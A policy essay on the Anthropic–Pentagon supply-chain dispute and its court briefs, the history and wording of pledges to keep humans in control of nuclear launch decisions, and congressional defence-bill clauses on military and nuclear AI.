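Many outsiders tried to influence the judges through amicus briefs, in which people who are not parties to a case advise the court. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from former service secretaries, former national security officials, 149 former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, filed one with the Institute for Security and Technology, which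 wrote the primer on AI in nuclear command. ChinaTalk joined researchers and other think tanks in another. Anthropic later counted 15 briefs. The docket shows only one for the Pentagon, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

In San Francisco, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that punishing Anthropic would make the people who best understood the technology afraid to discuss how it could go catastrophically wrong. Trade associations for government contractors described cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members feared similar treatment.

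Lin quoted both briefs to support her finding that the government's actions would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, which Anthropic had to show to win its free-speech claim. But the government had not disputed that point, so the briefs probably did not change the result. She relied much more on the government's own posts, memo and emails. The most important technical evidence came from Anthropic's head of public sector work, who explained how the Pentagon tested and installed Claude, and the government offered nothing to contradict him.

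The briefs had even less visible effect in Washington. In an April order, the D.C. Circuit (2026) said it had considered the first group of them but refused to suspend the designation. The judges thought the danger of interfering with military supplies during a war outweighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". In September the majority ruled for the government, which had one brief supporting it. Former officials could tell the judges that the Pentagon was making a mistake, but Katsas and Rao did not think it was their job to second-guess Hegseth on national security.

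After Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians again supported the company. They argued that its position strengthened America's lead in AI and conformed with Catholic teaching (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

Anthropic argued in its petition for rehearing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Courts seldom grant such petitions, but two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear this case (*The D.C. Circuit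 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

### Capability or supplier

The Pentagon moved to stop using Anthropic's products before the legal dispute was over. It had set a deadline of 30 September to end its dealings with the company, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. After the appeals ruling, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the Pentagon had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". Lin's injunction still protects the company's work for civilian agencies. It is less clear how the exclusion affects military contractors. In mid-October, Steptoe noted that the Pentagon had not yet posted the formal order it needed to apply the exclusion broadly.

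In 2018 the Pentagon lost one subcontractor on a young project and soon replaced it. Claude was probably harder to replace, because the armed forces had used it for longer and contractors had built it into their own products. The government was also reluctant to give it up. In April 2026, a month after the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy the model. The agency is part of the Pentagon, so a complete halt would have denied it a model it evidently wanted.

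There is no public measure of how much losing Anthropic's models hurt the Pentagon. It still had models from OpenAI and Google, and it now requires every AI supplier to accept any lawful use. The loss may have slowed some analysts and cyber teams for a while. It did not prevent the uses Anthropic had objected to, because the military can use another company's model for them. Whether it does will depend on the law, Directive 3000.09 and how much officers trust the model.

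A company's refusal would limit the military's capability only if every other company with a good enough model also refused. The Google employees had dismissed the point about Microsoft and Amazon, but it turned out to matter a great deal. In 2026 the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI before it had finished the paperwork against Anthropic.

Refusing has also become much more expensive. Google gave up one small contract in 2018 and still won a share of the Pentagon's cloud contracts in 2022. Anthropic told Lin that if the measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

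## The pledge to keep a human in nuclear decisions

In March 2021 the AI Commission that Eric Schmidt chaired asked the United States to declare that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In October 2022 the Pentagon published a one-sentence commitment that went further than the Commission's request, and by the end of 2024 Britain, France and China had made similar promises. The Pentagon accepted this limit with hardly any argument, although it later fought Anthropic over two restrictions in a contract. It had no plans to let a machine order a nuclear attack, so it gave up very little by making the promise.

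### A machine that retaliates

In the 1970s Soviet planners worried that American missiles might kill their country's leaders before they could order retaliation. Engineers designed Perimeter, a system to make sure the order would still go out, and it went on duty in 1985. Bruce Blair described it to Western readers in 1993. Much of what outsiders know comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on it, and from the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed him for *The Dead Hand* (2009).

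According to Yarynich, the General Staff would activate Perimeter only in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, while the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the General Staff, the power to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these rockets flew across the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

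The Soviet military also considered leaving out the officers and decided against it, according to Hoffman. The name "Dead hand" fits that rejected version, so it is misleading when applied to the system the Soviet Union built. Chris McGuire, who worked on the American pledge, told ChinaTalk that Russia is the only country with an automated decision system. If Yarynich was right, McGuire's claim is true only if Russia has since removed the officers, which nobody outside Russia can check. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty.

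Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who knows that somebody will retaliate even if he dies has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. The argument is fairly good for a country that might otherwise launch on warning. The danger is that a few officers in a bunker, cut off from everyone and believing their country destroyed, would have no way to find out if they were wrong.

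In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who had both taught nuclear strategy to Air Force officers, argued on the website War on the Rocks that America needed its own "dead hand". They feared that hypersonic and stealthy missiles would leave a president too little time to recognise an attack, choose a response and send the order. They suggested an AI system that would detect the attack and direct nuclear forces according to decisions made in advance.

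Their system sounds riskier than Perimeter. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake, but a system that must respond before the missiles land has to act on warnings of an attack. In November 1979, officers dismissed the false attack shown on NORAD's displays because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. A good program could make the same comparison, but it would have to be right every time, and its designers would have no real nuclear attacks to train it on.

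Jack Shanahan, then a serving general and head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gave the best-known reply a month later. He said he wanted AI almost everywhere in the Pentagon but hesitated over nuclear command, and that his immediate answer to the article was "No. We do not." McGuire has since given a fuller argument against automation. He thinks an automatic system might suit Russia, which he believes has less confidence that its people would carry out a launch order. American crews train to carry out such orders, and the United States has planned extensively for an attack that kills the president, so he thinks automation would add "substantial risk for minimal benefit".

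Lowther and McGiffin, who repeated their proposal in 2024, were right that a president might have only a few minutes. But he doesn't have to respond within those minutes if the submarines at sea will survive to retaliate later. McGuire himself expects better sensors and AI to make submarines much easier to find, perhaps within ten years, which would revive the case for a faster response.

### From the Commission to the Pentagon

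In its final report, the Commission asked the government to affirm publicly that only human beings could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to include the statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review. It also wanted American diplomats to press Russia and China for the same promise. The commissioners presented the pledge as existing policy that nobody had stated clearly enough. Unlike their request to Congress for billions of dollars for AI research, it needed no funding.

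They admitted that nobody could verify such promises but expected them to help anyway, and compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, though, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so an unverifiable promise would be worthless. Their argument works better if neither country wants to automate and each would do so only out of fear that the other already had. A promise from one country can then help the other hold back, provided the other believes it.

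McGuire, who had worked for the Commission before he joined the White House, suggested in mid-2021 that the United States declare that it would not use AI for nuclear decisions. He remembers the Pentagon's reaction as "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" Less than two years earlier, Lowther and McGiffin had explained why somebody might use AI that way, but most people in nuclear policy were not thinking about AI. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, recalls that people in the field were busy with late and expensive weapons programmes and with threats from Russia and China.

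McGuire says the sentence "slipped into the review almost because they had bigger fish to fry". Vaddi remembers it slightly differently, saying the people who drafted and approved the review wanted something about AI in it. Both could be right if a few officials cared about the sentence and the rest saw no reason to object.

This is one of the clearer cases of outside influence on nuclear doctrine. The Commission made its proposal first and named the document where the sentence should go, and one of its own staff took the idea to the White House. The main weakness in the evidence is that it comes from McGuire, who has an interest in taking credit, and from a former colleague in the same conversation. But in their account, the idea got through because nobody was paying attention, which people who exaggerate their influence don't usually say.

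It is harder to know whether the review would have included such a sentence without the Commission. Think tanks and academics had already been discussing AI and nuclear weapons for a few years. In June 2022 Britain promised in its defence AI strategy to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI, so a government could adopt the idea without the Commission. But the Pentagon's puzzlement suggests that it would not have proposed the sentence itself in 2022.

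### "Informing and executing"

The review promises to keep a human in the loop for all "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. The Commission had asked only for a person to authorise their use. The words "informing" and "executing" extend the promise to what happens before and after the president decides.

"Executing" covers the steps after the president has chosen an option, from the coded order to the crews who fire the weapons. The pledge appears to rule out software that would pass an order straight from the president to a missile. People already carried out these steps, so complying required no changes.

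"Informing" is a much more ambitious commitment, because it covers the warning and advice that reach the president. The Pentagon would break the promise if a program combined satellite and radar data and sent the president a warning of a Russian attack without an officer's assessment. But if an officer saw the warning on a screen and had 30 seconds to confirm it, the Pentagon could say it had kept the promise, even if the officer had no way to check the warning and always pressed the button.

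The promise also covers only "critical" actions, a term it leaves undefined. An officer's judgment that missiles are on their way surely counts. A less clear case is a language model's summary of Russian troop movements that an analyst includes in the president's morning briefing three days before a crisis. The Pentagon can decide in secret whether such a summary counts.

McGuire seems to read the pledge more narrowly than it is worded. He insists that a person must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. After that, he says, "all bets are off", and AI would probably make many decisions, potentially including some about using more nuclear weapons. That is hard to reconcile with the pledge's words "In all cases", unless the president's first order covers everything that follows.

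Vaddi describes a hypothetical case in which a president approves an option to destroy China's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then hunt for mobile launchers without his approval for each one. No American nuclear weapon works this way today, and Vaddi is looking about 30 years ahead. A person would have decided to use nuclear weapons, but software would have chosen when and where some of them exploded.

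McGuire would probably accept a second rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapons, at least for now. American officials have long complained about Poseidon, Russia's uncrewed nuclear torpedo, partly because it might start a war by accident. According to McGuire, the Commission and the White House also looked for other military decisions to reserve for people but found no clear place to draw a line. He blames the pace of automation and the Pentagon's reluctance to give up its advantages.

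### Britain, France and China

The United States, Britain and France made the pledge together in a paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement that recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members not to acquire the weapons. They submitted the paper at the end of July 2022. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) places it at the "2020" conference, which was the official year of a meeting that the pandemic had delayed.

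The Pentagon sent the classified Nuclear Posture Review to Congress in March 2022 but did not publish the unclassified version until 27 October, after the joint paper had come out. Vaddi's recollection that Britain and France followed the review is therefore right only if he counts from the classified version.

The joint paper replaced "human in the loop" with "human control and involvement". It also changed the reference to the president's decisions to "sovereign decisions", since Britain's prime minister and France's president control their own countries' weapons. It kept the phrase "critical to informing and executing". The shared wording makes it very likely that the three governments worked from one draft, though it doesn't show who wrote that draft.

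China was harder to persuade because, as McGuire says, it rarely agrees to say anything about its nuclear policy. Unofficial talks with Chinese experts predated the pledge. From 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and security. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the two sides. The European Leadership Network's confidential dialogues also included Chinese experts.

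Such meetings let Chinese experts hear an idea and criticise it before their government has to answer. The meetings may have made the American request seem less like a trap. But there is little evidence that they changed Beijing's position, and the official effort explains the result reasonably well. The Commission had told the US government to seek China's agreement, and Vaddi says American officials worked on it for a couple of years. In November 2023 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May.

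On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording was close to what the Commission had originally wanted, but much narrower than that of the American review, since it left out "informing" and "executing". Vaddi hesitates to call it an agreement, but he counts it as a success that both governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting.

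The sentence required little of China, which has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first and has usually planned to retaliate after an attack. It could matter more in future because, according to the Pentagon's annual reports, China is building the satellites, radars and procedures to launch on warning. Chinese leaders would then have a few minutes to decide whether to launch, as American presidents do.

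Russia has made no similar promise, though Saltini reports that Russian experts agree that people should and will decide whether to launch. Perimeter, at least as Yarynich described it, would be consistent with the statement Biden and Xi agreed to, because officers in the bunker would make that decision. Russia's refusal to make the promise therefore doesn't show that it wants a machine to decide.

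### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It "demands" human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system, whether or not the system uses AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines that put this into practice, to rule out systems that start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own, and to tell other countries voluntarily what they have done.

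The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*), so no country with nuclear weapons supported it. The earlier committee vote was 115 to 8.

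Britain and France voted against a resolution that mentions their own pledge, probably because of how it differs from that pledge. The resolution drops the word "critical", so the demand covers every computer in the system. It calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, a claim no nuclear power likes to endorse. It also treats nuclear command as a subject on which other countries may expect reports.

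The Trump administration was also growing more hostile to international rules on AI in general. At the same session it opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although the United States had voted for a similar one in 2024. The American delegation complained that the broader resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

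The table shows where each text requires a person to be in control.

| Text | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning and advice beforehand | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Commission, March 2021 | Yes | No | No |
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes | If "critical" | If "critical" |
| American, British and French paper, July 2022 | Yes | If "critical" | If "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Yes | No | No |
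| UN resolution, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

How a government voted on the UN resolution is a poor guide to whether it would let a machine launch its nuclear weapons. India abstained, but in October 2026 its delegate told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable*. North Korea is more worrying because its 2022 law on nuclear forces orders a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. This may mean standing orders to officers rather than launch by computer, but the law leaves little chance for anyone to stop and think.

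Early drafts of the final document at the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference mentioned AI in nuclear command. InDepthNews reports that Russia alone opposed the passage and that a later draft dropped it. The conference then failed to agree on any document, for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. AI was not the main obstacle. The conference president told reporters that a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme was "a very important reason" for the failure, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

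Countries without nuclear weapons have kept asking for this pledge. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### Does a person in the loop make war less likely?

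The pledge allows AI in early warning and decision support, as the Americans who wrote it intended. McGuire calls it "profoundly wrong" to summarise the Commission's position as no AI in NC3. He expects AI to be very useful in detecting attacks. Vaddi adds that a president gets a few more minutes to think if software can combine intelligence and sensor data that much faster than people can. Software might also show that an earlier strike had destroyed a target, so the president need not fire at it again.

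Saltini agrees that AI can help with narrow tasks if other systems and people can catch its mistakes. But she warns that recent models can report nonexistent objects with high confidence, and that users can't see how the models reached a conclusion. An officer can satisfy a rule that a human must be in the loop and still stop checking the software after watching it get a thousand test cases right, or distrust it so much that he ignores a real attack.

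In December 2024, three weeks after the meeting in Lima, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) warned that such pledges might provide "little more than an illusion of safety". It proposed that governments instead limit the probability of an accidental launch, for example to 1 in 10 million per year. The paper took this approach from civil nuclear power. American regulators decided in 1986 that a reactor should have a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation, and they left engineers some freedom in how to meet such targets.

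To estimate the risk, analysts draw an event tree, multiplying how often a fault occurs by the probability that each safeguard fails to stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system reports a convincing but false attack once a year. The other sensors fail to expose the error one time in 1,000. The officers on duty then fail to notice it one time in 100, and the president, after hearing from them, orders a launch one time in 100. The risk is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million per year, which is equal to the limit.

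If the AI system that misled the officers also prepares the president's briefing, and he believes it nine times out of ten, the risk rises to about 1 in 110,000 per year. That is 90 times the limit, even though the same people are still in the loop. This is the best argument for looking at the whole system, because the pledge requires officers and a president but doesn't require them to have independent information.

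Nobody knows the actual risk of an accident. A country would need about 30 million years without one to show, from its record alone and with 95% confidence, that the risk was below 1 in 10 million per year. An event tree avoids some of this problem, because engineers can test a sensor thousands of times. But they can't test a president's decisions that way, and those matter as much as the sensor's performance. Saltini and Pan admit that their methods are weak on human and organisational failures. They argue that governments that find they can't estimate the risk will at least have learned that promising human control isn't enough.

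Critics also object that there is no simple way to verify a pledge. An inspector could visit a command centre, find an officer at every desk and still not know whether the officers ever overruled the software. But a numerical limit would be at least as hard to verify. China could not check an American estimate without seeing the secret designs behind it, so a limit would be more useful to a country's own engineers than to another country as a promise.

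Even without verification, the pledge rules out the worst design, a fully automatic system. An American official who proposed one now would have to explain why the United States was abandoning a public promise to its allies and to China. McGuire had no such promise to point to when he arrived at the White House in 2021. But the pledge would have changed nothing in June 1980, when people were involved at every stage and still sent bomber crews to start their engines because of a faulty chip. It also leaves the president the same few minutes to decide, because the review that contained it kept the option to launch under attack.

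### Strategic Command in 2026

The Trump administration has kept the principle. According to Vaddi, a Pentagon spokesman said in early 2026, during the dispute with Anthropic, that it was still policy to have a human in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that nobody was considering a change. As Vaddi summarises it, the statement covers the decision itself but doesn't mention the warning and advice that inform it, where the Pentagon is most likely to use AI. Congress had already written its own version into law, which also refers to human action in carrying out the decision.

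Strategic Command is already using AI widely. In October 2024 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, said advanced AI would give the United States "decision advantage". In March 2026 his successor said AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help analyse vast amounts of data. Daryl Kimball quoted both in a July 2026 speech in Italy, the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

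Neither statement shows that Strategic Command has broken the pledge. "Integral" could mean that AI now sorts maintenance records and satellite pictures, or that it helps officers judge whether an attack is real. The command also has conventional missions, and its commanders have an incentive to sound enthusiastic about AI when the defense secretary wants everyone to adopt it quickly. Outsiders can't tell which uses the Pentagon has classed as critical.

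Kimball also worries about the plans officers prepare long before a crisis. If AI helps choose the targets and predict how Russia would respond, it influences the options in the president's briefcase. Officers may have years to check that work, which is much safer than asking them to check a warning in 30 seconds. But a president with ten minutes to pick an option can't easily find out which parts of it came from a model, or whether anyone questioned them.

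## Advocacy groups and the annual defence bill

The 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop was Pentagon policy, so a later administration could drop it without asking Congress. In April 2023 three Democrats, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Representative Ken Buck, introduced a bill to put the main part of it into law. The bill would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapon system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, without "meaningful human control", a phrase campaigners against autonomous weapons had been using for ten years. Neither house voted on the bill.

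In June 2026 a similar ban appeared in the Senate committee's draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027. Congress had already passed a much weaker clause on the same subject, and an advocacy group had claimed some credit for it.

### How a bill becomes a clause

Most stand-alone bills die in committee, as their sponsors know, but a bill gives its sponsor a finished text, a list of supporters and some press coverage to take to the people who write the defence authorization act. Basumallik and colleagues describe that act as one of the few "must-pass" bills each year. Congress has often used it for purposes well beyond running the armed forces. The 2019 act effectively banned the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons, began as a proposed amendment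 to a defence act.

Each year the staff of the House and Senate armed services committees draft a base text. This is the best place for an outsider's clause, because it stays in unless somebody removes it. Committee members then vote on amendments, and the full House and Senate can add more. A conference committee is formally responsible for settling the differences between the two versions, though in recent years the leaders of the two armed services committees and their staff have often done this informally. Both houses must then accept or reject the result as a whole.

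A clause that appears in only one version of the bill needs a negotiator willing to defend it. Negotiators sometimes keep part of a disputed ban by turning it into a report or a statement of policy. They work in private, so a group's claim to have saved a clause at this stage is hard to disprove.

### Section 1638

The weaker clause is section 1638 of the fiscal year 2025 act, which became law in December 2024. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the wording. The first half is a "sense of Congress", a formal expression of opinion, and is mostly favourable to AI. Congress thought AI could help protect strategic communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient and improve the computer models used to maintain nuclear weapons. It added that the military should take care not to expose its most important weapons to new dangers.

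The second half is a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether by affecting how the weapons work, how crews check that an order is genuine, or "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

The 2023 bill would have cut off funding for using autonomous systems to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a launch. Section 1638 is a statement of policy and forbids nothing. Its wording presupposes that the president makes the decision, and it calls for human action only in carrying that decision out. The Pentagon's 2022 sentence also covered actions critical to "informing" the president, but Congress left those out. Section 1638 is broader than the 2023 bill in one respect, because it also covers checking whether orders are valid. A program that wrongly accepted a forged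 launch order would violate the policy even if people then fired the missile.

Some supporters read more into the clause than it contains. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* describes it as directing that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control". The act does not contain those words, which come from the campaigners and the failed bill.

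### Encode's claim

Encode, which campaigns for rules on advanced AI, says it "helped develop key aspects" of section 1638. According to its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the group worked with the offices of both armed services committees and led a coalition of former defence officials, AI safety researchers and arms-control experts.

The claim is plausible. The group names Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs as its allies in Congress. Jacobs sat on the House Armed Services Committee, so the group had a way to reach the people writing the act. "Helped develop" is also a fairly modest claim, and the legislators the group names could easily have contradicted it if it were false.

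The public record doesn't show which words Encode supplied, if any. Markey and Lieu had been asking for a ban since 2023, and the Pentagon had made its own promise in 2022, so the committee staff had other texts to borrow from. The clause's wording is also closer to the Pentagon's than to a campaign group's. Weapon-safety officials were already writing about "positive measures" in 1960, and a group worried about AI in nuclear command would have had little reason to begin with AI's advantages. Encode may have asked for something stronger and accepted this clause instead. A draft showing the group's changes would settle the question, but committees seldom release them.

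The group overstates its results. It says the measure "ensures" that AI will strengthen human decision-making, but a statement of policy cannot ensure that. In the same announcement, it calls California's SB 1047 "landmark" legislation, although the governor had vetoed that bill about three months before section 1638 became law.

For most lobbying claims of this kind, my best reading of the evidence is that the group probably helped to get a clause into the act, but outsiders cannot tell how much the clause would have differed without the group.

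### Notices and a committee

Several clauses in the act for fiscal year 2026 require the Pentagon to provide information about its use of AI. Under Section 1061, the Pentagon must now notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of waiving the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09. It must describe the weapon, give its reasons and say how long the waiver will last. The notice must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can attach a classified annex.

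Congress had already required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, in the 2024 act, and annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, in the 2025 act, according to Basumallik and colleagues. Human Rights Watch had asked in 2023 for limits on waivers and more public scrutiny. Section 1061 adds a little public scrutiny but does not limit waivers. Legislators can find out that the Pentagon skipped a review, but by then the weapon might have been in combat for a month.

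Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee covers advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across a wide range of tasks). It must propose a policy for adopting and controlling such systems, with guardrails to preserve "appropriate human decision-making", and study what America's adversaries are doing. Its report is due by 31 January 2027.

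That is a lot of work for a committee with no staff or budget of its own, which has to meet only once every three months. At the end of June 2026 there was still no public sign that the Pentagon had met the 1 April deadline for creating it. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will pass the work to subordinates and produce a report that avoids the difficult questions. Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing in March, and they think such attention from even a few legislators could help.

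Another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says it helped section 1533 survive the final negotiations. That section orders the Pentagon to create a framework for assessing AI models. ARI's claim is even harder to check than Encode's, since a clause can survive because nobody objects to it. The section also has a gap that matters for nuclear command. The Pentagon must assess all its "major" AI systems by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A tool for a small team of nuclear planners could fall below that number.

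### The Senate's text of June 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic prompted several Democrats to write bills on military AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban three uses of AI, including launching or detonating nuclear weapons, according to her office's *AI GUARDRAILS ACT 1 PAGER* (2026). Gizmodo reported that Senator Adam Schiff proposed giving a human commander the final say over what autonomous weapons do and requiring detailed records of how the military chose its targets. On 2 June Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that would also ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons.

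Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the most important bill on 8 June. Two days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence act that largely followed it. The bill came too late to have persuaded the committee, but Reed was the committee's senior Democrat and could propose the language himself. According to the Arms Control Association, the Republican majority had accepted the language into the base text.

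Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam supplied substantial parts of the text from a bill of their own. In Kelly's home state of Arizona, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) gave him the main credit in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Accounts of who deserves credit for a clause can therefore differ even when the bills are public and only a few weeks old.

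The committee's text would write the directive's senior reviews into law and keep its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would partly define that phrase by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

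Putting the reviews into law would make them much harder to remove. On 5 June President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to eliminate "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid use of AI. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that the Senate's text would effectively override this order. That slightly overstates the effect. The Pentagon could still rewrite the rest of the directive, though abolishing the reviews would require a new law.

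The text still falls short of what campaigners asked for. In a joint letter that June, ARI and its allies asked for a human operator to approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". The committee required supervision, which could mean watching a weapon that picks its own targets. ARI nevertheless welcomed the Senate's draft as stronger than the House's. It also cited its own poll, in which 75% of Americans agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment rather than being left entirely to AI. The Pentagon could also agree with that statement, so the poll is weak support for requiring approval of each target.

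Requiring a person's judgment also does little when the person has bad information. In the war with Iran, a missile attack on a school near a military base killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that the Maven system had used information from when the school was part of a military compound, and that people had failed to update the database. If he is right, a better record of target data might have helped investigators afterwards, but people were already involved in the decision. Just Security makes the wider point that military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons can also harm civilians.

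### Launch, detonation and targeting

On nuclear weapons, the committee returned to a provision similar to the launch ban in the 2023 bill. The new provision would forbid using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

| | 2023 bill | Section 1638 of the 2025 act | Senate committee's text for the 2027 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Spending federal money on using an autonomous weapon system, without meaningful human control, to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a launch | Nothing outright. AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards. | Using autonomy or AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon |
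| Whom it binds | Any part of the government that spends the money | Nobody, in an enforceable way | The Pentagon |
| Who could enforce it | Congress, through the budget and its auditors | Nobody, though Congress could ask questions | Congress, through hearings and the budget |
| Outcome | No vote in either house | Law since December 2024 | Still under negotiation in early December 2026 |

A court would be unlikely to enforce any of these, because somebody would have to show that a secret system had injured them personally. If the system had already launched a missile, a lawsuit could not prevent the harm.

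The word "detonation" could matter. Pranay Vaddi has imagined weapons that would search for mobile launchers after the president had approved a nuclear attack, and would explode without a person choosing when. The 2022 sentence is less clear about such weapons, but the Senate's text seems to rule them out. It would presumably still allow an ordinary fuse that sets off a warhead at a fixed height, since people choose the height beforehand.

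The committee left out Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting, a subject the 2023 bill had also covered. The Arms Control Association does not report why, but a ban on targeting would restrict the Pentagon much more than a ban on launch. Nobody there is known to want a machine that launches missiles. Strategic Command, however, calls AI integral to its mission, and a ban on targeting could stop work that its planners already do or hope to do soon. Without that ban, AI could still influence the war plans long before a president has to choose one, which is the problem Daryl Kimball raised.

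### A stalled bill

Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it even though it contained his own provision because he, like other Democrats, objected to the cost and to Trump's decision to go to war with Iran without Congress. On 14 July the full Senate voted 50–46 in favour of beginning debate, ten short of the 60 votes needed. The leadership withdrew the motion on 23 July, according to BillTrack50.

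The House had passed its own version the day before. MeriTalk gives the vote as 219 to 206, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) gives it as 216 to 212. The House bill would require the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons and consider many of the same issues, but leaves it more freedom to decide how to address them. Both versions include a system for reporting AI incidents, so that part is a good candidate for the final act, while the Senate's firmer rules need more support to be included.

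Outside groups kept up the pressure while staff negotiated. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put robust limits in the final act. The public dispute, however, was about other issues. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported in early December that some lawmakers feared the act might fail for the first time in decades because of divisions over the Iran war and a total of more than $1 trillion. If the act failed, a clause on nuclear launch could be lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

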